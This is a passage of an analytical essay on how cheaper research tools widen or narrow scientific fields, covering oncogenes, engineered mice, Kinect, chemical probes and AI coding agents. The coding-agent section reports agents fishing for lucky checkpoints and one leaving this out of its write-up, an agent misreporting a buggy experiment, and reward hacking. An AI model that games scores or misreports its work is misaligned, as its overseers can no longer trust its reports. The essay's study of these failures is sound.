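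Doability covers most of the barriers to entry described in the first section, including the difficulty of finding a question whose answer the researcher could recognise, which code libraries rarely help with. But a doable problem may not be important. A senior investigator complained to Fujimura that new faculty members needed quick data for their first grant applications, so they avoided the fundamental problems and added one small piece to a "well-plowed field". Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen articles a year.

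Sparse autoencoders were a similar package, with a theory of how models store concepts, a training method and a supply of obvious next experiments.

Theodor Boveri proposed in 1914 that cancer begins with a fault in the chromosomes of a single cell, as Sonnenschein and Soto recall in *Why is it that despite signed capitulations, the war on cancer is still on?* (2017). Researchers could not test such ideas at the level of genes until the mid-1970s. The rush into cancer genes depended on a theory, techniques for testing it, and people to promote both.

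### Promoters, buyers and money

Promoters of oncogene research started annual meetings in 1984, spoke to journalists, and wrote review articles proposing experiments for specialists in other fields. One person told Fujimura that most of the audience at a talk for cell biologists were awed and couldn't judge the weak points in the data.

Many tumour virologists had their own reasons to adopt the oncogene theory. They had depended on the Viral Cancer Program of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, which a review committee attacked in 1974 and the institute broke up in 1980. The genes they had studied caused cancer only in laboratory dishes and animals, and the theory let them work on human cancer instead.

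The institute's director, Vincent DeVita, could now present nearly $1 billion of spending on viruses as a success. Oncogenes also gave him something to pitch to politicians. "Molecular genetics is a term nobody in Congress understands," he told Fujimura. "Oncogenes they know." Students followed the funding too, including one who had moved his thesis from immunology to an oncogene after his professor pointed out where the money was.

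Fujimura obtained these figures from the NIH's database of funded projects. The growth column is calculated from the others.

| Category | Start | 1987 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncogene projects | 54 (1983) | 648 | 12-fold |
| Oncogene funding | $5.5 million (1983) | $103.2 million | 19-fold |
| Funding for genetic manipulation in cancer research | $16.3 million (1977) | $194.4 million | 12-fold |

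The oncogene rows probably overstate the rush. The NIH had no oncogene category before 1983, so its first count may have missed projects, and some of the later growth may be existing work given a fashionable new label. The last row is a better guide and implies growth of about 28% a year for ten years, though prices nearly doubled in that time.

Some of the money for oncogene research must have come from other research. The NCI's total budget rose by about $100 million, from $1.2 billion in 1984 to $1.3 billion in 1987, while NIH oncogene funding rose by about $98 million between 1983 and 1987. The periods differ slightly, the budgets are rounded, and other institutes may have paid for part of the oncogene work. Even so, unless most of the rise in oncogene funding came from relabelling existing work, there can't have been much new money left for anything else.

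DeVita admitted in 1983 that other work had to be cut. Chemotherapy had already lost about 30% over six years, in his view for good scientific reasons. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, the country's oldest and largest cancer centre, shifted its research from immunology to molecular biology.

### Did it pay off?

The best evidence in favour is a drug approved more than forty years later. RAS genes were among the first oncogenes found in human tumours, in 1982. On 26 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved daraxonrasib, a pill that blocks RAS proteins, for advanced pancreatic cancer. The FDA (2026) describes it as the first targeted therapy of its class. In the trial behind the approval, patients on the drug lived for a median of 13.2 months, against 6.7 months on chemotherapy, according to OncLive's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic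 Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026). That is a large gain for people who had mostly run out of options, but it is far from a cure.

Sonnenschein and Soto, biologists at Tufts University, think the whole approach failed. In their theory, cancer starts when the organisation of a tissue breaks down, and mutations come later. Their 2017 article collects gloomy statements from leaders of the field. A 2012 meeting of experts concluded that lasting remission was still rare in most cancers. Watson, whose laboratory had published the manual, called the search for cancer genes "remarkably unhelpful". Sonnenschein and Soto complain that laboratories carried on as before.

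"Capitulation" is too strong a word for some of this evidence. One of the leaders the two critics quote, the former NCI director Harold Varmus, says in the same passage that research has shown cancers to be diseases of the genome. The critics also have a rival theory to promote. *Rethinking cancer evolution* (2024) raises a more serious objection. It attributes most of the improvement in patients' survival over 40 years to earlier diagnosis, surgery and radiation, and finds that targeted drugs have shown little power to cure. *Origin of cancer* (2026) is also sceptical that mutations cause all tumours, but it credits the mutation theory with significant advances in treatment.

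The simplest version of the genetic theory of cancer has not held up. Frank (2025) points out that people can have many of the key mutations in their pancreas without any obvious tumour. Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein argue in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (2025) that much of the evidence against the theory came from gene sequencing itself. Funding for the popular approach paid for tools that researchers then used to find evidence against it, much as Kantamneni and Engels used Gemma Scope to test sparse autoencoders.

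Most researchers now accept that mutations are one cause of cancer among many, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cancer* (2019). In 2011 Weinberg and Douglas Hanahan added the ability to escape the immune system to their well-known list of the traits that cancers share, and stressed the role of the normal cells around a tumour. Cancer researchers thus returned to some of what Sloan-Kettering and others had moved away from in the 1980s.

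The rush seems to have been productive and to have drawn some of its funding from other lines of research. No one can know whether they would have done better with that money. Immunology and cell biology, though neither disappeared, are better candidates for what was lost than Sonnenschein and Soto's theory, which they proposed only around 2000.

Fujimura's study can't show how large the loss was, or how much of the rush would have happened if the techniques had been harder. She followed one bandwagon in one country, without a comparison field, and she leaves open whether packages of theory and methods matter as much in other bandwagons. Economists have since measured how cheaper tools affected research in other parts of biology, where they could find a comparison group.

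## Engineered mice, chemical probes and the Kinect sensor: measured effects of cheaper tools

In the late 1990s, academics suddenly got easy access to some genetically engineered mice, while access to others did not change. Economists could use the second group as a comparison for the first.

### Opening up DuPont's mice

In the 1980s, biologists invented three ways to engineer research mice. Knock-out methods delete a gene, Oncomouse methods insert one that makes the animal prone to cancer or another disease, and Cre-lox methods switch a gene off in one tissue only. Patents covered all three, but the University of Utah never enforced its knock-out patent, and researchers could order knock-out mice at roughly cost from the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit repository in Maine.

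The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two patents and did enforce them. Its licence required yearly reports on experiments, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories, and gave DuPont a claim on revenue from any product resulting from the research. Few universities signed. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the licence could breed a new mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

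The NIH negotiated an end to most of these restrictions for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and a year later for Oncomice. Researchers could then get Cre-lox mice from the Jackson Laboratory under a simple agreement without paying royalties. The change was smaller for Oncomice because the laboratory had already been distributing them in defiance of DuPont. Some paperwork remained, such as the addendum for mice containing DuPont's technology in NIH's *Model MTA-TO* (2004), a template for sending research materials to other institutions.

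Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements as a natural experiment. They linked each of 2,171 mice to the paper that first described it, and counted later papers citing it up to 2006 as a measure of how much researchers used the mouse. The agreements affected 28 Cre-lox mice and 102 Oncomice. The comparison group consisted of 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 mice with spontaneous mutations. Leaving out a term for the first two years, when new research would not yet have reached print, the model is

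log(expected citations) = paper effect + age effect + year effect + Ψ × (1 after an agreement, otherwise 0)

The paper effect accounts for some mice being more useful than others, the age effect for the usual rise and fall of citations, and the year effect for growth in mouse research as a whole. Ψ measures the remaining change. Its estimate was 0.264, and e^0.264 ≈ 1.30, so papers on the opened mice received about 30% more citations a year than they otherwise would have. The gain was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Oncomice (27%), as one would expect if access caused the gain.

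### New people and new subjects

Murray and colleagues also had a theory of why access might widen research. Academics can choose what to work on, and many won't want to take the obvious next step in their own line of work. Suppose a researcher wants to take that step with probability α, and succeeds with probability p. If nobody else can get at the materials, the line advances with probability αp. With open access, there is some chance φ that a researcher from another line will take the step instead, and the probability becomes

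[α + (1 − α)φ]p

With invented values of α = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, it rises from 0.5p to 0.7p. The same exchange lets people use a mouse to study subjects its makers never considered.

To test this, the team split the citations by whether the citing paper's author, institution, keyword or journal had already been linked to that mouse. The table shows the change in citations after the agreements.

| Feature of the citing paper | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
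|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% (weak evidence) |
| Keyword | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

Most of the growth came from people who hadn't used the mouse before, and the keywords suggest they took it into new subjects. The agreement on Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to obtain, increased citations in basic research journals, while the one on Oncomice, which had mostly been risky to use commercially, increased them in applied journals.

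Free access could stop people from building new tools, because they can no longer charge for them. The published version of the paper (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agreements didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But academics made many of these mice for their own experiments, so the result is less reassuring for tools that someone has to be paid to build.

The number of treated mice is small, especially for Cre-lox, where the result rests entirely on 28 papers. The team found no sign that the mice covered by the agreements were already pulling ahead beforehand, but its year-by-year estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest trend.

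A second problem is that "new" means new to that mouse. A geneticist who had spent ten years on knock-out mice and then ordered a Cre-lox mouse would count as a new author. If many people made this switch, some of the opened mice's new users came from the comparison group, and the 30% is too high for the reason given in the first section. The switch doesn't add anyone to the field, though it may still have been worth making, since a mouse with a gene switched off in one organ can help answer questions that an ordinary knock-out can't.

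Some of the apparent widening of research topics may come from how the team counted keywords. Citations rose by 30% and new keywords by 26%, so each citing paper introduced roughly as many new keywords as before, but old keywords didn't grow. The team seems to have counted each distinct keyword only once a year for each mouse, so further papers on a familiar subject would add little to the count.

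### A $150 depth camera

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling Kinect, an accessory that let people play video games by moving their bodies. It contained a depth sensor and software that tracked movement in three dimensions. Computer vision researchers had been doing this with cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and code they had to customise for each setting. Kinect cost $150 and did much of the processing itself.

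Microsoft didn't intend Kinect for research. Adafruit, a maker of electronics kits, offered a prize for software that would connect it to other devices, and Microsoft responded by threatening to involve the police. A Spanish student won the prize a week after the launch, and Microsoft soon dropped its opposition. The drop in cost was therefore sudden for scientists and unrelated to developments in their field, which removes the worry that the tool became available because the field was already growing.

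Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used a database of computer science and electrical engineering papers to compare researchers' work in the four years before Kinect's launch with the four years after. They studied 12,549 people who had already published on motion sensing and 9,590 who first did so after the launch. They matched each group with other researchers who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and range of topics before 2011. For the second group, they also matched on how closely people were connected to motion-sensing researchers through shared papers.

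| Group | Papers a year, 2007–2010 | Papers a year, 2011–2014 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers to motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| Their comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Established motion-sensing researchers | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Their comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

Dividing each group's ratio by its comparison group's gives a gain of about 67% for the newcomers and 11% for the established researchers. In the full statistical model, the gains are 65% and 9%, so the established researchers did not lose out when the Kinect took over part of their work.

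Both groups also spread their work over more subjects. Furman and Teodoridis used software to sort paper abstracts into about 50 topics a year. The newcomers covered 43% more distinct topics than their comparison group, and 21% more without their motion-sensing papers. The increase for the established researchers was 5%. One newcomer who had worked on sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants, and one specialist adapted vision software to diagnose malaria.

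### Who counts as a newcomer

The 65% is probably much too high because of how the study defines newcomers. It counts people who published on motion sensing after the launch, and it measures their output during the same period. People who write more papers have more chances to write one on motion sensing, so this definition favors productive researchers.

An invented example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose every paper has a 5% chance of touching on motion sensing, and Kinect makes nobody more productive. Someone who writes two papers in the four years after the launch has a 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% chance of becoming a newcomer, while someone who writes eight has a 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% chance. The newcomers would then be far more prolific than their comparison group even though the two had identical records in 2010, so matching on past output can't remove the effect.

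The same problem affects the finding that newcomers also published 36% more on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis take this as a sign that the benefits of Kinect spread beyond motion sensing, but it could equally mean that the group contains people who were having a productive few years. The 9% figure for established researchers doesn't have this flaw, because the study identified them from papers written before the launch.

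A count of authors appearing in the database for the first time is better evidence that Kinect brought people into motion-sensing research. From 2007 to 2010, between 0.9% and 1.04% of these new authors arrived with at least one paper on motion sensing. The share was 1.3% in 2011, the first year after the launch, and 2.5% in 2014. The count has no comparison topic, but the share began to rise only after Kinect launched.

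Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the Kinect's automation, low price and publicity. They believe that automation mattered more than price, since gains in highly cited work went to rich universities as well as poorer ones. Microsoft sold more than 8 million Kinects in two months, and few research tools get that much attention. The effects of TransformerLens and Gemma Scope are also hard to separate from publicity, because each is associated with a famous laboratory or researcher.

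*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) used the arrival of Kinect to study who worked with whom. Afterwards, teams needed motion-sensing specialists less, and specialists from other subjects joined through generalists, whose broader knowledge let them connect the two subjects. A team may still need someone who can see what a tool is good for, even when the tool replaces an expert's labour.

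### The genome arrived and the favourite proteins stayed

Some free resources don't change what people study. The draft human genome, published around 2000, gave every biologist a list of human proteins, including thousands that nobody had studied. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) checked whether research had shifted towards those proteins. The same group published a short version in *Nature* as "Too many roads not taken".

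They began with protein kinases, a family of 518 proteins that includes many drug targets, and counted the papers on each one in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Before the catalogue of human kinases came out in 2002, the 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84% of the papers. The same 50 accounted for 77% in 2003–2008 and 74% in 2009. The 300 least popular accounted for only 5% in 2009, so a kinase in the top group still had, on average, almost 90 times as many papers as one in the bottom group.

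The few kinases that did become widely studied, such as BRAF, had a newly discovered link to a disease. Isserlin and colleagues attribute the neglect of the rest to habit, grant reviewers and a lack of tools. Grant applicants have to show preliminary data and explain why the work matters given what is already known, and both are easier for a familiar protein. When a genome-wide experiment produces a list of interesting proteins, scientists tend to pick one they can already buy reagents for.

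### Chemical probes and the orphan receptors

To test the role of tools, the team studied nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing which molecules they responded to, and called them orphans. All looked like promising drug targets, and companies tried to make a chemical probe for every one. A chemical probe is a small molecule that switches a particular protein on or off, so that a researcher can see what the protein does in a cell or an animal. The companies succeeded with only some of the receptors.

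By 2009, eight receptors that had attracted little work before 1995 had become major subjects of research, and all eight had a high-quality probe that anyone could buy. The 19 receptors in the family with the most papers all had such a probe, but only 2 of the other 29 did. For several receptors, the papers announcing the first probes were among the three most cited on that protein.

The quality and availability of tools both seem to have mattered. Chemists had described molecules for many of the less studied receptors, but these worked poorly in cells, didn't survive in the body or weren't for sale. Isserlin and colleagues conclude that links to disease attract the first interest in a protein, and that whether the interest lasts depends on the tools available. Consistent with this, research on ion channels, which have few selective probes, followed links to disease.

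The causation could also run the other way, because suppliers stock the molecules that people ask for, and a company will spend longer perfecting a probe for a protein that already looks important. Some receptors may be easier both to switch on and to learn from. The companies tried to cover the whole family rather than only the popular receptors, which reduces these worries but doesn't remove them. Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate causation from correlation.

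Six receptors in the family, all targets of drugs on the market, accounted for 71% of the papers in 1999 and 72% in 2009. The new probes mostly determined which of the other receptors shared the remaining 28%. Probes can therefore draw research to a neglected protein without making the field less concentrated.

### Building tools for what nobody studies

Isserlin and colleagues recommended making good reagents for all human proteins, even those not yet in demand, and selling them without restrictions. In 2014 the NIH began a similar programme, Illuminating the Druggable Genome, for understudied members of protein families that drugs can often act on. It came to focus on kinases, ion channels and G-protein-coupled receptors, the last of which are the targets of a large share of existing drugs. The programme paid for laboratory tools and data on these proteins and for Pharos, a public database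 that gathers what is known about each one.

The NIH programme is harder to evaluate than the mouse agreements because the NIH chose proteins that had few papers. With counts starting near zero, some rise was likely whatever the programme did. Researchers also gained other help at the same time, notably AlphaFold's free predictions of protein structures, which from 2021 covered almost every human protein, whether or not it was on the NIH's list. Comparing the number of papers on the listed proteins before and after the programme would wrongly attribute these other gains to it.

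Based on the orphan receptors, a better test would compare the listed proteins for which the programme made a usable tool with those for which it tried and failed. Both groups would have started out obscure, with the same database entries and publicity, so they would differ mostly in whether they had a tool. The remaining risk is that proteins that are easy to make tools for are also easier to study.

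### AI tools and the range of science

The strongest evidence for narrowing comes from the use of AI itself. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers and identified those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-using research as a whole covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and the scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work.

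They attribute this to AI drawing people towards subjects that already have plenty of data. A method that learns from examples works best where earlier researchers have collected many, so it speeds up established subjects more than it opens new ones. The same could happen in alignment research if tools work best on questions that already have datasets.

This evidence is less like an experiment than the mouse study, because nobody gave AI to some fields and withheld it from others. The scientists who adopted AI early were probably more ambitious or better funded to begin with, which matters most for the figures on individual careers. The contraction in topics is harder to explain by ambition alone, but it is modest, at under 5%, and could partly reflect which subjects suited AI in the first place.

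### When tools widened research and when they narrowed it

The studies disagree partly because they measured the range of different things: Furman and Teodoridis looked at each researcher's work, Murray and colleagues at the work on each mouse, and Hao and colleagues at a whole body of research. The first two ranges can widen while the third narrows.

Suppose ten researchers each work on a different topic, and a new tool leads all ten to spend half their time on an eleventh. Each now covers two topics instead of one, which looks like a large gain in diversity. The new topic, however, takes half of all the effort, and each of the old ones takes 5%. A standard measure of the effective number of topics is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

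before: 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10

after: 1 / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.6

A field could become much more concentrated even as every researcher in it diversifies. The mouse and Kinect studies don't rule this out, because neither measured how concentrated its field became.

Widening was clearest where a useful tool already existed and something specific kept people from it, such as DuPont's licence or the price of a depth camera. Furman and Teodoridis mention two similar results for openly available research materials. The published estimate for the mice is a gain of 22% to 43%. Earlier work on public collections of biological materials found that depositing a material raised the research that referred to it by 50% to 125%. The genome sequence also removed a barrier, but for most proteins researchers still lacked antibodies, probes and a justification for funding that would satisfy a grant panel.

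The Kinect also drew people from many subjects because researchers could point it at a patient, a robot or an archaeological site. A chemical probe works on one protein, much as a feature dictionary works on one model, and draws researchers to that protein. Whether a set of such tools widens a field depends on what they are built for. Builders who follow demand will make them for proteins or models that are already popular, while the companies that tried every orphan receptor ended up with probes for several that no one had been studying.

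The gains also take time to appear. The effect on the opened mice roughly doubled after the third year, which fits the idea that people who take a tool into a new subject must first learn that subject. The Kinect study ends four years after the launch, so it can't show whether the sensor's users spread out further afterward. TransformerLens, Gemma Scope and Inspect are younger than the mouse agreements were when the agreements' effect reached 43%.

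## Coding agents: shared tools when code is cheap to write

Most of the tools described so far saved people from writing code by hand. By 2026 researchers could also give much of that work to a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, runs them and corrects its own errors. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, a 21 April post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) wrote that building an interpretability tool or starting on research is often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt".

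Their post describes software that Zach Goldfine built while learning interpretability from ARENA's course. It lets a coding agent repeat a published study on a new model. The user names the paper and the model in a sentence, and small models run on a MacBook. Goldfine used it to produce a draft replication, on six open-weight models, of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts. The post also describes Davide Zani's InterpKit, which reduces common experiments, such as steering a model, to one-line commands.

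Lin and colleagues worried that people couldn't easily find such work, so they created Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications sorted by topic. Anyone can add to it, and it accepts blog posts, datasets, notebooks, videos and "agent skills" (instructions that a coding agent can follow). At launch, most of it had yet to be filled in. It can help people avoid repeating finished work, but it won't stop two people from starting the same project in the same week. A listing also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the result.

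### What agents finish unaided

OpenAI measured its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

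OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. The researchers were also experts who could tell when an agent had failed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent succeeds with probability p, checking its work takes c hours, and the person redoes any failed attempt from scratch. The expected time is

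c + 3(1 − p)

With p = 0.46 and half an hour of checking, this comes to 2.1 hours, a saving of almost a third. If a newcomer needs an hour and a half to check, the total is 3.1 hours and the agent saves nothing. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a failed attempt may need only a hint. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

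At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A student working at the median rate for a twelve-week summer would spend $144,000. Small projects cost much less, but newcomers can't assume they would match OpenAI's success rates on a small budget.

### Agents against a recent human invention

A month earlier, Epoch AI had tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training a language model. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent method designed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

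Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and counted only improvements within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention them in its write-up.

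Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of it. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly agents are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast, and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Still, a newcomer in late 2026 couldn't rely on an agent to supply a good idea or an honest account of how well it had worked.

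### Overnight research on sparse autoencoders

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt quickly. David Chanin, SAELens's main developer, describes such a case in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. The score came from *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built because tests on real language models were often too noisy to separate good SAE designs from bad ones. It uses artificial activations made from about 16,000 known features, so a researcher can check exactly what an SAE has recovered.

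One of its measures is the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often a feature is right when it is active) with recall R (how many of the concept's true occurrences it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With invented precision and recall values of 0.95 and 0.82, F1 is 0.88. The best SAE design in the original paper also scored 0.88. A probe trained with the correct answers scored 0.97.

Chanin wrote a task file and ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop. In each round, Claude proposed a change, coded it, trained a sparse autoencoder for about 20 minutes on one graphics card and wrote a report. The score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day. Some changes were Chanin's suggestions or options already in his code. But Claude also found a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that Chanin hadn't known about, and adapted its method into a new encoder.

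The gains may not carry over to real models. Training a small set of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B costs about a dollar, but Chanin estimates that properly evaluating one design change can easily cost over $1,000, because the results are noisy and each test needs many repeats. His early results were mixed, and one version of the new encoder seemed to fail on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a separate audit by Chanin, found that two measures in SAEBench, the standard suite for real models, shouldn't be used.

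Noise is a bigger problem when an agent can try many more ideas than a person. Suppose that a score varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and that none of the ideas work. On average, the best of 10 attempts will look about 0.015 better than the starting point, and the best of 100 about 0.025 better. A commenter whose team had automated research on probes reported on Chanin's post that the team's early gains came from "climbing randomness". The team guarded against this by reporting results on data that the search hadn't used. Chanin agreed that much automated research would turn out this way, but thought it worthwhile if even a tenth of it proved useful.

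Another commenter had run agents on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. Those agents found a different improvement and reached 0.989, also without testing it on real models.

### What happens to the five costs

Coding agents shorten the engineering more than any other part of entering an agenda. In the invented example from the first section, a researcher needed 60 days to write their own code and three to learn a shared library, so the library saved 57 days. If an agent cuts the 60 days to six, the library saves three. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

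Coding agents don't lower the cost of computing, and they may raise total spending because they can keep a graphics card running day and night. They also don't give anyone access to a closed model's activations or to enough memory for a 405-billion-parameter model.

Agents can help beginners gain know-how. They can draw on a wide literature, as the 2010 paper shows, and explain methods. They can also help readers run and change the notebooks that come with *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which reproduce key findings. But agents can be confidently wrong. One of Claude's experiments for Chanin tested nothing because of a bug, yet Claude reported that the idea didn't work. Chanin noticed the mistake, which a beginner might have missed.

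*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of skill directly. It gave ten agent set-ups a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the feature that best matched it in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features. The agents wrote test sentences, saw which features were active and chose one. The table compares the features chosen by the best overall agent with those chosen by experts.

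| Measure (averages over 20 concepts) | Experts' features | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| How prominent the feature is on matching text | 100 | 74.3 |
| How well it separates matching text from lookalikes | 98.9 | 92.9 |
| How strongly it steers the model towards the concept | 57.8 | 30.3 |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 |

The agents were good at designing comparisons but often misread the measurements. The steering gap between the experts' features and the agents' may be exaggerated. Some of the experts' features were public steering presets, used at their preset strengths, while the agents' features had to pass a check against garbled output.

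Agents help least with finding a question whose answer the researcher could recognise. eWeek reports that high-level planning was a small part of what OpenAI's agents did. Even the answer to a narrow question, such as what one SAE feature means, can be hard to check. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that 38% of the automatic explanations of 50 features were judged flawed, and describes an agent built to do better. The agent only matched the existing software's scores, and human experts scored below both. The score probably doesn't capture what makes an explanation good, though the experts may have been poor at the task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds that such explanations vary from run to run and often can't be compared with a known right answer.

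### Which shared tools keep their value

Coding agents probably reduce the value of convenience libraries the most. TransformerLens never saved more than a few dozen lines of code on a single experiment, and an agent can write those in minutes. A one-line command like InterpKit's still helps people who don't use agents, but they could now ask an agent for much the same thing in English.

Trained artefacts stay valuable because most of their cost is computing. Tan and colleagues' agents needed Gemma Scope as much as a student would. Hosting services such as NDIF also stay valuable, because they provide hardware and because OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time on code for running and serving models.

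Tested code now matters more for preventing errors than for saving time. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, reviewed 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, often in loading the model, matching activation shapes or setting up the software. The standard was strict, since one failed check in any of three automated reviews was enough. TransformerLens loads models and names their activations consistently, so it might prevent some of these errors, but Bai and colleagues didn't compare projects that used such a library with projects that didn't, so how many is unknown.

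Shared formats let newcomers skip stages of a project. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning, built a tool that searches circuit graphs for small wiring patterns, a technique from systems biology. It reads any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so Kenney didn't need to write a circuit tracer. Some developers now design tools for agents as well as people. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes a library with ready-made workflows and overnight experiment loops. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* introduces a free tool that lets agents work in notebooks.

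Tools for checking results may now be the scarcest shared tools. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, so reviewing 500 projects would take 1,100 hours, more than half a working year. Their automated reviewer found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, plus 51 that people had missed. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from the same group, warned that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is also at least partly automated, and said that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the automated evaluators.

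### Freed researchers or more of the same

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, make the hopeful case. They write that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers, so if agents take over the well-specified problems, people can work on the rest. Their own test at Anthropic, in April 2026, used such a problem. A strong model learned from a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

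PGR = (trained model − weak model) / (best possible − weak model)

According to the summary *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, people scored 0.23 on the test in seven days, and nine copies of Claude scored 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the method on a production model, the gain was only half a point, which was not statistically significant. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) also mentions reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without solving the problem.

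There is little evidence yet that agents have freed people to work on neglected research directions. OpenAI's measured contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. But the company linked this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The figure also doesn't show which safety topics gained.

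There is somewhat better evidence that agents increase the volume of research where feedback is automatic. When Anthropic (2026) extended its automated research in August, it chose problems where a benchmark could show whether a fix worked, partly for safety, because a person judging vaguer work might miss an agent's mistakes. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk called interpretability a "dream problem" for agents, since the experiments need only a model and some computing power, the claims are testable and many toolkits already exist. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit this description, and two people independently set agents to improve them within weeks of each other, after Google DeepMind's team had lost much of its enthusiasm for new designs. Chanin was already an SAE specialist, so in his case the agents probably increased output without drawing anyone away from another agenda.

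Lin and colleagues suggest that ideas borrowed from distant fields, like Kenney's, are the ones agents are least likely to try. Claude's use of the 2010 paper counts slightly against this, though that paper came from a closely related subject. Interpretability Explorer could eventually provide better evidence than these few cases, because its entries are sorted by topic. If new entries are mostly in topics with automatic benchmarks, agents are probably adding to work that was already easy to score. But the map covers only interpretability, so it wouldn't show anyone who used the time saved to move into a different agenda.

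## What the cases share: why tools favour cheap experiments

Coding agents do best when a program can score each attempt within minutes. The older tools also favoured work that can be scored quickly, but less strongly. The table compares the six alignment tools with four from other sciences.

| Tool | Cost it cut | Main cost left | Who came in | Already popular? | Evidence that the tool brought them |
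|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Engineering | Finding a question, until guides and problem lists offered some | Students and junior researchers | No | Weak: courses, mentoring and Anthropic's papers came at the same time |
| Gemma Scope | Computing | Telling whether a feature is useful | Groups with small budgets, including critics of SAEs | Yes, near its peak | Weak: the boom came first |
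| NDIF | Access to large models | Storing and moving activations | Academics, though nobody knows how many were new | Yes | Weak: usage figures only |
| Inspect | Engineering of agent tests | Deciding what to measure | Software engineers, government institutes | Yes | Weak: the surge in benchmarks came earlier |
| devinterp | Engineering | Mathematics | One confirmed outside group | No | Fair, and it points to a small effect |
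| Coding agents | Engineering | Checking results, finding questions | Mostly people already in the field, it seems | Mostly | Very weak: a few cases |
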